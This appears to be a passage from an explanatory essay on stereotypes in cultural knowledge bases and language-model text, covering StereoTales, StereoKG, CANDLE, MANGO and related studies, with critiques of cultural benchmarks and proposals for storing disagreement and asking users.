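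COMET and Numberbatch are now mostly of historical interest, and people are far more likely to meet stereotypes in text from a general-purpose language model. In the largest recent test of such text, *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models from ten providers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to write stories of about 200 words in ten languages. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as a low income or a religion, and a situation, such as going to a job interview, and the models chose everything else.

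Combining 79 possible facts with 36 situations gave 2,844 stories per model in each language, or more than 650,000 in total. Three language models then read each story and recorded the main character's age, religion, education and other attributes. The researchers counted an association if it was statistically significant and its "lift" was at least 2. Lift is the share of characters with attribute *b* among those specified to have attribute *a*, divided by the share of all characters with *b*. If 5% of all characters were Jewish but 10% of those working in finance were, the lift would be 2.

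This produced 1,580 distinct associations. A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom rated whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype, and the researchers counted it as harmful if the median rating was at least 4 out of 5. Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. The project's summary, by Le Jeune and colleagues, lists how many models shared each one:

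| Specified attribute | Attribute that appeared unusually often | Models |
|---|---|---:|
| Low income | Basic education | 23 |
| Conservative | Retired | 23 |
| From South or Central America | Basic education | 14 |
| Works in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 |
| Woman | Administrative job | 3 |

Some of these match real statistics. People with low incomes, for example, do have less education on average. Le Jeune and colleagues argue that a true pattern can still do harm if stories keep repeating it. "Harmful" seems a strong word for the link between conservatives and retirement, which is probably a fairly mild cliché. The long-standing stereotype of Jewish financiers is more serious. When a character worked in finance, business or law, the models that showed this pattern made them Jewish about nine times as often as usual.

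The closest match in StereoTales to COMET's "poverty" answer is the link between South or Central America, a category that includes Mexico, and basic education. StereoTales has no counterpart to "terrorism", because it recorded characters' demographic attributes and not what they did. A model could make all its Muslim characters violent without affecting the results.

Standard tests miss much of this. Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of whether a model relies on stereotypes. In the stories, no single character is a stereotype, since a banker can be Jewish. The pattern appears only across many stories, so a user who reads one can't notice it. Telling the models not to use stereotypes reduced the number of associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

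### Why these results can't be blamed on ConceptNet

StereoTales measured only what the models wrote, so it cannot show whether the link between Latin America and poor education carries over from COMET's earlier answer. Le Jeune and colleagues explicitly avoid drawing causal conclusions from the associations. They suggest that models share stereotypes because they share training data and methods of alignment, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour.

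ConceptNet is public, so some of its assertions may well be in that training data. They would be a tiny part of it, and the same stereotypes appear in many novels, news stories and forum posts. A shared stereotype does not show that one source got it from the other, particularly when the stereotype is centuries older than both.

The differences between languages are also evidence that the stereotypes have more than one source. About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages, and they often fitted the local culture. In English, for example, the models tended to describe Latin American immigrants as less educated, while a different stereotype about immigrants appeared across several Western European languages. If the associations came mainly from ConceptNet's English-speaking volunteers, we would expect more of them to appear in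 every language. To measure ConceptNet's contribution directly, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with its assertions and one without.

### From stereotyped text to harm

The evidence becomes weaker at each step from a stored assertion to a person's life.

| Level | Evidence | Link to a crowdsourced knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped content | Insults and stereotypes that anyone can look up in ConceptNet | Direct |
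| Stereotyped output | COMET's statements and the generated stories | Likely, but its size is unknown |
| Effects on users | Psychological experiments with statements that did not come from these systems | Inferred |
| Decisions about people | Hypothetical examples about hiring | Inferred |

Whether the first two levels count as harm depends on how harm is defined. If representational harm counts, an insult in ConceptNet is harmful even if it never changes anyone's mind. Someone who thinks harm requires a victim would want evidence about the people who read the statements or the people they describe.

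The studies of COMET, the embeddings and StereoTales don't provide evidence of harm. Mehrabi and colleagues warned their crowdworkers that the statements might be offensive, but did not measure whether reading them caused distress or changed anyone's views. StereoTales collected a British panel's opinions about which associations are harmful, but did not measure harm itself.

Effects on users are still plausible. Hearing a sentence that praised a group made children do worse at a game, and generic beliefs predict how adults judge strangers. But the children heard the sentence from experimenters, and the adults' beliefs had formed long before the study. A more direct test would give some people a writing assistant that uses ConceptNet and others the same assistant without it, then compare what the two groups believe.

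The most serious possible harm is allocative harm, in which a system withholds a resource or opportunity from someone. Speer gave a realistic but hypothetical example in which a résumé search ranks women lower because the program rates "he developed software" as more likely than "she developed software". Gonen and Goldberg gave a similar hypothetical example, in which a program still detects words associated with women after debiasing.

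Speer's restaurant program was an experiment on real reviews, and its bias came from web text. Restaurants could have lost customers if a company had used the program's rankings. Perspective was a real service that websites could use to moderate comments, so a high score might have led a moderator to hide a harmless remark about Islam. Speer's post reports the scores but not what moderators did with them, and it does not trace the scores to ConceptNet.

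ConceptNet's clearest route into commercial use was through the company Luminoso. In 2017 Luminoso's text-analysis products used an adapted version of Numberbatch as their starting point for learning what words mean, and ConceptNet's developers planned to add the debiased version next. If a client used those products to compare customers' comments, biased embeddings could have made comments that mentioned certain groups look more negative than they were. Finding out whether that happened would require the products' results and a record of how clients used them.

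## Cultural knowledge taken from the web and from language models

Researchers who want large collections of statements about cultures now usually extract them from web pages and social media, or prompt a language model to write them, rather than asking volunteers to type them. *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues* (Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum, 2024) describes MANGO, a collection of 167,000 statements about some 11,000 cultural groups. A language model wrote it in under five hours for $112, whereas GlobalMind's volunteers needed six months to enter 32,254 sentences.

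Volunteers at Open Mind Common Sense were trying to state things that everyone knows. People who post on Reddit or write travel pages have other purposes, and a language model's output has no single author. With these sources, it is harder to find out who made a claim about a culture, where the claim is supposed to hold and how many people it fits.

### What strangers ask on Reddit

Deshpande, Ruiter and colleagues (2022), in *StereoKG*, searched Reddit and Twitter for sentences that fitted templates such as "Why are Germans...", "Why don't Americans..." and "Hindus are so...". They assumed that a question reveals what the person asking takes for granted, so that someone who asks why Germans are obsessed with water already believes that they are. Software turned the questions into statements, grouped similar ones and reduced each group to a single assertion. The 11,259 questions and statements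 yielded 4,722 entries about five nationalities and five religious groups, counting atheists as one.

Many of these questions probably came from outsiders, since people seldom ask why their own group does something ordinary. The forums included AskAGerman and AskAnAmerican, where foreigners ask locals questions. A local's reply such as "We aren't, that's a myth" would not have matched any template, so StereoKG could keep the foreigner's assumption without the correction. For Muslims, StereoKG drew on forums for atheists and former Muslims as well as for believers.

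Three students, one German, one Indian and one Iranian, judged 100 entries, half taken from single posts and half from groups of similar posts. On average, the students had heard of 29% of the repeated claims and 13% of the others. They also found the repeated claims more believable, but still rated them only 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4. Repetition was therefore a sign that a claim was well known, but not a good reason to believe it. None of the students was American, Chinese or French, so they judged the entries about those nationalities as outsiders.

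Deshpande and colleagues say that StereoKG does not separate true cultural knowledge from stereotypes, and they use the two terms interchangeably. One of their aims was to help software recognise hate speech, and a list of common prejudices could help with that even if they are all false. Their hate speech results were inconclusive because the two test sets contained only 9 and 33 posts with relevant stereotypes. They also warn that someone could misuse the data in a question-answering system, which would then present strangers' assumptions about the French, for example, as facts.

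### Sentences from eight billion

CANDLE, which Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2022), in *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*, introduced, draws on a cleaned copy of much of the English-language web. It covers 386 groups, defined by place, religion or occupation. For food in different countries, it worked as follows:

1. Find sentences that mention a country. Out of 8 billion sentences, 300 million did.
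2. Keep the generic ones, using rules adapted from GenericsKB, which left 13 million.
3. Keep those that a classifier judges to be about food, which left 769,000.
4. Group sentences with similar meanings into 42,000 clusters, and have GPT-3 write a summary of each.
5. Identify the main concepts in each cluster, such as a dish.
6. Rank the clusters and remove the weaker ones, which left 8,800.

The collection has 1.1 million sentences in 60,000 clusters. The second step keeps "Germans like their currywurst" and rejects "I visited Germany to eat currywurst". This choice is reasonable for collecting general knowledge, but the rejected sentence shows that its writer was a visitor, while anyone could have written the accepted one.

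CANDLE's ranking favours statements that are frequent, specific, relevant and distinctive of a group. This produces more informative results than asking GPT-3. For example, CANDLE includes the statement that the Chinese wear white at funerals, whereas GPT-3 wrote that people in China wear coats in winter. But favouring distinctive statements also makes groups look more different than they are, as GlobalMind's lists of differences did.

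Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated 100 statements from each of several collections. The last column gives the share of statements that at least one of three workers found inappropriate or offensive.

| Collection | Plausibility (0 to 2) | Offensive |
|---|---:|---:|
| StereoKG | 0.54 | 18% |
| Quasimodo | 0.68 | 13% |
| Acharya and colleagues | 1.32 | 2% |
| CANDLE's summaries | 1.50 | 1% |

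CANDLE did very well, but it had an advantage because its source had already excluded pages with offensive language, and most of its topics, such as food and clothing, are less likely to attract insults than questions like "Why are the French so...". Most Mechanical Turk workers live in the United States or India, so they were probably outsiders to China, Germany and France, three of the five countries in the test.

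CANDLE takes its sentences from web pages, so a reader can in principle check who wrote them. It also drops clusters that come from too few websites. But it does not record whether a writer belongs to the group being described, so a travel agency's page counts as much as a local cook's. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the output reflects prejudices and advise against using it without a thorough review.

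### Asking a language model for contrasts

MANGO began with concepts from ConceptNet and CANDLE and with CANDLE's list of places and religions. The researchers prompted GPT-3.5 either with a concept, to generate statements about how different cultures regard it, or with a culture, leaving the model to choose the concepts. They ran each prompt five times, then repeated the process with the new concepts and cultures in the output. Finally, they grouped similar statements and used the model to summarise each group.

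Every example in the prompts contrasted two or more cultures, which made the model more likely to do the same. Its output for "chopsticks" described them as standard in Japan and "considered exotic" in Western countries, although many people in London or New York would not consider them exotic.

MANGO gives each statement a frequency, which is the number of times GPT-3.5 produced it. The statement that tipping is uncommon in Japan and may seem rude has a frequency of 9 because the model wrote nine versions of it. This frequency does not count separate people, as it would if nine volunteers had each typed the statement. MANGO's filters also removed any statement whose cultural label contained words such as "some", "few" or "parts of", because the researchers considered such labels too vague. The filters would therefore remove a statement about "some parts of Asia" but could keep one about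 "Asia".

Mechanical Turk workers gave MANGO 1.61 out of 2 for avoiding stereotypes, compared with 1.54 for CANDLE and 0.85 for StereoKG. They often disagreed on what counts as a stereotype, and about a fifth said they were unfamiliar with the cultures they were judging.

Raters also preferred dialogue that language models wrote using MANGO, but one of the published examples shows a weakness of such ratings. In it, Ali, a Tunisian visitor, is planning his birthday in Tokyo with his friend Hiroshi. Without MANGO, GPT-3.5 had Hiroshi suggest drinks and a night out in Shibuya. Given a MANGO statement that the Japanese celebrate birthdays with "symbolic rituals", it had Hiroshi suggest praying at a shrine and having their fortunes told. All three raters preferred the second version overall. It is more specific to Japan, but most young people in Tokyo would probably find the night out more normal.

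Nguyen and colleagues call such cultural knowledge a "dual-use technology" because people can also use it to discriminate. They admit that nobody can trace MANGO's statements to a source, and they recommend weighing the risks before using MANGO in products.

### Chains of customs in five countries

Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs as Cultural Archives* that isolated facts leave out much of what people know about their culture. A wedding, for example, is a sequence of steps that depend on one another. They therefore had GPT-4o write chains of if–then statements about China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan. For every country except England, they did this in English and in the national language, using Modern Standard Arabic for Egypt.

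The researchers listed 65 everyday subjects, such as breakfast, punctuality, wedding gifts and mourners' clothes. For each one, they asked the model for as many if–then statements as possible, each with one of five relations:

- what the person will want to do next
- what the person must do beforehand
- how the action affects the person
- what other people will want to do next
- how the action affects other people

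The program then expanded the statements about what someone will do next. For example, if the model had generated the statement that when a couple decides to marry, their families will want to meet, the program would prompt it to fill in the steps between the decision and the meeting and to add what happens afterward. The program merged actions with nearly the same meaning and repeated the expansion three times. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 37,363 statements in English and 16,709 in the other languages.

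Two people from each country judged a sample of 50 chains in each language. They were native speakers who had lived in the country for at least ten years and whose parents both came from there. These requirements are much stricter than those for the judges in the tests of CANDLE and MANGO, though two people are still very few. The table gives the average percentage of "yes" answers.

| Country and language | Specific to the country | Correct | Coherent chain |
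|---|---:|---:|---:|
| England, English | 40.0 | 96.6 | 82.9 |
| China, English | 80.8 | 86.9 | 70.2 |
| China, Chinese | 59.1 | 85.2 | 59.9 |
| Egypt, English | 56.9 | 89.2 | 96.1 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 13.4 | 82.8 | 89.9 |
| Japan, English | 72.7 | 88.3 | 42.9 |
| Japan, Japanese | 55.9 | 83.4 | 63.9 |
| Indonesia, English | 40.0 | 81.0 | 72.2 |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 42.1 | 70.7 | 73.9 |

English did better in nine of the twelve comparisons, which surprised Tonga and colleagues. They suggest that the model had too little training text in the other languages. Another possible reason is that people writing about Egypt in English often write for foreigners and explain what is unusual about it, while Egyptians writing in Arabic have no reason to. If so, the English statements may seem more "Egyptian" because they describe the country from outside. Tonga and colleagues did not test either explanation.

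Judges counted a statement as correct if both actions made sense and the relation between them fitted, so "if someone buys groceries, they will want to cook" would count as correct in any country. They did not estimate how many people in their country follow a custom, so a chain could be correct, coherent and specific to Japan even if it described a wedding that few Japanese couples have.

To test whether the material was useful, the researchers gave it to 12 smaller language models answering multiple-choice questions about Indonesian and Arab culture. They did the same with MANGO. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

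| Material added | Indonesian test, English prompts | Indonesian test, Indonesian prompts | Arab test, English prompts | Arab test, Arabic prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MANGO | +0.6 | +1.0 | −1.3 | −1.7 |
| English statements | +0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| English chains | +0.7 | +0.6 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| National-language statements | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.4 | −1.3 |
| National-language chains | +1.2 | +0.4 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

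The gains on the Indonesian test were small, and on the Arab test the added material usually made the answers worse. The effect also differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. Two models each scored 49.3% on the Arab test without added material. With the same Arabic statements added, one rose to 59.6% and the other fell to 37.2%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

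The Arab test covers 13 countries, but the researchers had extracted statements only about Egypt. Some of the wrong answers may therefore have come from applying Egyptian customs to other Arab countries. That can't be the whole explanation, because MANGO covers many more groups and also lowered the scores.

The chains worked better for writing stories. Three models wrote five-sentence English stories set in China, Egypt and Indonesia, and people from those countries rated how well each story reflected their culture. Giving the models a chain to draw on raised the average score by about 1.1 points out of 10. The results were less consistent when the models wrote in the national languages, and in Arabic only one of the three improved.

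Tonga and colleagues included a small check for stereotypes, though these were not the focus of their study. Two native speakers read 30 statements about weddings and death for each country and language and said whether they contained stereotypes or unfair generalisations. The answer was "yes" 20% of the time for the Japanese statements about Japan, 8.3% of the time for the English ones, and never for the statements about China in either language. Thirty statements are too few to be reassuring, since a sample of that size could contain no stereotypes even if they made up nearly 10% of the collection. Tonga and colleagues advise against using the material in products without considering the risks, and the MANGO paper gives the same advice.

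### Tests that reduce culture to trivia

Developers judge whether a model understands culture with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 of them and argued that many treat culture as a list of facts or a set of uniform national values. They identified six design choices that cause this:

- drawing on websites whose users are mostly Western, urban and male
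- treating countries as cultures
- treating a few annotators as representatives of their group
- reducing moral judgements to survey scales
- treating the majority's answer as correct
- removing the context of a situation

One benchmark groups Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Another includes people's varied explanations of social norms, but models are trained on the most common judgement. Anthropologists would regard that disagreement as part of the culture, since people argue about what their customs require and change them over time.

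These criticisms apply equally to the collections. If a benchmark rewards the answer "white" to a question about Chinese funerals, a developer can raise a model's score by giving it CANDLE's statement on the subject. The higher score would not show whether the model can help a family in Shanghai decide what to wear to a funeral.

In their review, AlKhamissi and colleagues support their argument with examples but do not measure how common each problem is. They chose the benchmarks by hand and do not claim that the selection is representative. One of the 21 entries in their table, CoCo-LM, is a method of training language models, not a benchmark. They also did not test whether better benchmarks would lead to better treatment of users.

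### The case for collecting cultural data anyway

The people who build these collections reply that a system without cultural data still makes cultural assumptions, usually Western ones. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a conversation in which GPT-3's answers don't account for the user being in China, where people see dragons as benevolent and, according to the paper, espresso is hard to find. The answers fit China better when GPT-3 is given statements from CANDLE. The remark about espresso was out of date, since coffee chains had thousands of shops in Chinese cities by 2022.

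*Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* provides some evidence of a Western default in GPT-4o. Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) asked the model to rate social norms, first without mentioning a culture and then as someone with an American, Chinese, Indian or Iranian background. The distance between the two sets of ratings, where zero means identical, was 0.12 for the United States, 0.20 for Iran, 0.24 for India and 0.33 for China.

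That comparison is between the model's default answers and its own imitation of each nationality. The distance for China may be too large, because the model seems to exaggerate how different Chinese people are. Chinese participants moderately agreed that "it is bad to work all of the time", but GPT-4o, when answering as a Chinese person, most often disagreed. The comparisons with real survey answers in *The American Ghost in the Machine* are stronger evidence that models' defaults suit some countries better than others.

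The builders are therefore right that leaving out cultural data is not neutral. But this alone does not justify using a particular collection, because a model that replaces an American assumption about dinner with a stereotype about Mexican dinners is no more accurate.

### Labels, percentages and disagreement

One obvious improvement is to store more information with each statement. The four collections differ in how much they keep.

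| | StereoKG | CANDLE | MANGO | Tonga and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the words | Reddit and Twitter users | Web pages, summarised by GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
| Groups covered | 10 | 386 | About 11,000 | 5 countries |
| Traceable to | Original posts | Web pages | Nothing | Nothing |
| Meaning of a high count | Many similar posts | Many similar web sentences | The model repeated itself | No count given |

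All four of them label statements with a group, which ConceptNet's basic format could not do. There is some evidence that such statements are useful. Adding two relevant statements from CANDLE to each of 500 quiz questions about cultures raised GPT-3's accuracy from 77.0% to 81.4%, while adding sentences GPT-3 had written itself lowered accuracy slightly, to 75.4%. But the questions were about what is typical of a group, so the result does not show that the statements help with questions about individuals.

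Keeping the source would allow a program to prefer trustworthy websites or to separate insiders from outsiders. Nguyen and colleagues suggest searching the web for the sources of MANGO's statements and ranking them, but did not try it. A search might also find a page that makes the same claim but is not where the model learned it.

None of the collections gives the percentage of people a statement fits, and neither counts of posts or web pages nor ConceptNet's scores can provide it. Surveys can measure it, but they are expensive and go out of date. Asking language models for the percentages is cheaper, but their estimates tend to understate how much societies differ. Nobody seems to have tested whether adding percentages to a cultural knowledge base changes how people use it.

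Another proposal is to keep disagreement instead of replacing it with the majority view. Liu and colleagues report that Iranian participants were divided about whether their culture discourages young bachelors from living alone, while GPT-4o predicted that most Iranians would strongly agree that it does. A database that stored only the most common answer would also hide this division. AlKhamissi and colleagues want benchmarks to record such disagreements, and they mention a method that models each annotator's views separately. They add that its usefulness is limited because datasets seldom include much information about the annotators.

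### Review by members of the group

People from a community can recognise errors that outsiders miss. For SeeGULL, a 2023 dataset of stereotypes from around the world, language models proposed stereotypes and people from the regions concerned judged them. Sunipa Dev, one of its creators, and colleagues also collected stereotypes directly from people in India. Developers mainly use such lists to test models for prejudice, but they could also compare these lists with a collection like MANGO to find statements in it that need checking.

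In a small check by Tonga and colleagues, native speakers objected to a fifth of the statements in Japanese, which shows that this kind of review can find problems. But people also stereotype their own cultures. Liu and colleagues asked people from China, India, Iran and the United States to write down social norms suggested by film plots from their own countries, and had GPT-4o do the same. Other people from those countries rated the human-written norms as more stereotypical than the model's. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be more relaxed about stereotyping their own group.

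The human-written norms were also more specific to the culture, and the model's norms were safer partly because they were more generic. Across all the norms, specificity and stereotyping had a correlation of 0.46, so a reviewer who removes everything that sounds like a stereotype will probably also remove useful cultural knowledge. Reviewers would do better to correct a statement than to delete it, for example by adding that a custom is mostly rural or that young people have given it up.

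### Asking the user

No collection can cover every group. In *Meta-Cultural Competence*, Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) point out that people belong to many overlapping groups, and that nearly everyone belongs to at least one that is poorly represented in the data. They imagine an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the friends who use it. When people with different habits arrive, its imitations stop working. The octopus would do better to notice that its knowledge no longer fits and learn from the newcomers.

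Saha and colleagues call the equivalent skill in an AI system meta-cultural competence. The system has to account for the fact that customs vary, even when it lacks information about the custom in a particular place. It also has to tell users what it is assuming and what information it lacks, then get that information from them with as few questions as possible.

They measure awareness of variation with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a model gives the possible answers probabilities *p*ᵢ, the entropy is

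*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

People drive on the right in about two thirds of countries and on the left in the other third. A model asked which side people drive on, without being told the country, should be uncertain. If it assigns probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, its entropy is 0.92 bits. If the question names Kenya, where everyone drives on the left, the entropy should fall towards zero. A model that confidently answers "right" to the general question is treating one group's custom as universal.

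Saha and colleagues tried this on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with 25 questions about China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States. Naming the country reduced the model's uncertainty for only 12 of the questions about India and the United States, and for only 6 about Iran. This demonstration tested only awareness of variation. Saha and colleagues also argue that systems should ask users about their culture, but they report no experiment in which a system did so.

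When a question concerns the user, asking them has clear advantages over using a database. The answer is current, comes from the right person, and doesn't require guessing a nationality from a name. But asking takes the user's time, and a system cannot question someone who is absent, such as the guest in an e-mail about dinner. Saha and colleagues accept that culture can provide a reasonable first estimate when a system knows nothing else about a person, as long as the system revises it.

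Cultural data can also help a system decide what to ask, much as Blum's teacher would use a statistic about dropouts. A mistake in the data would then lead to an unnecessary question instead of a false belief about someone.
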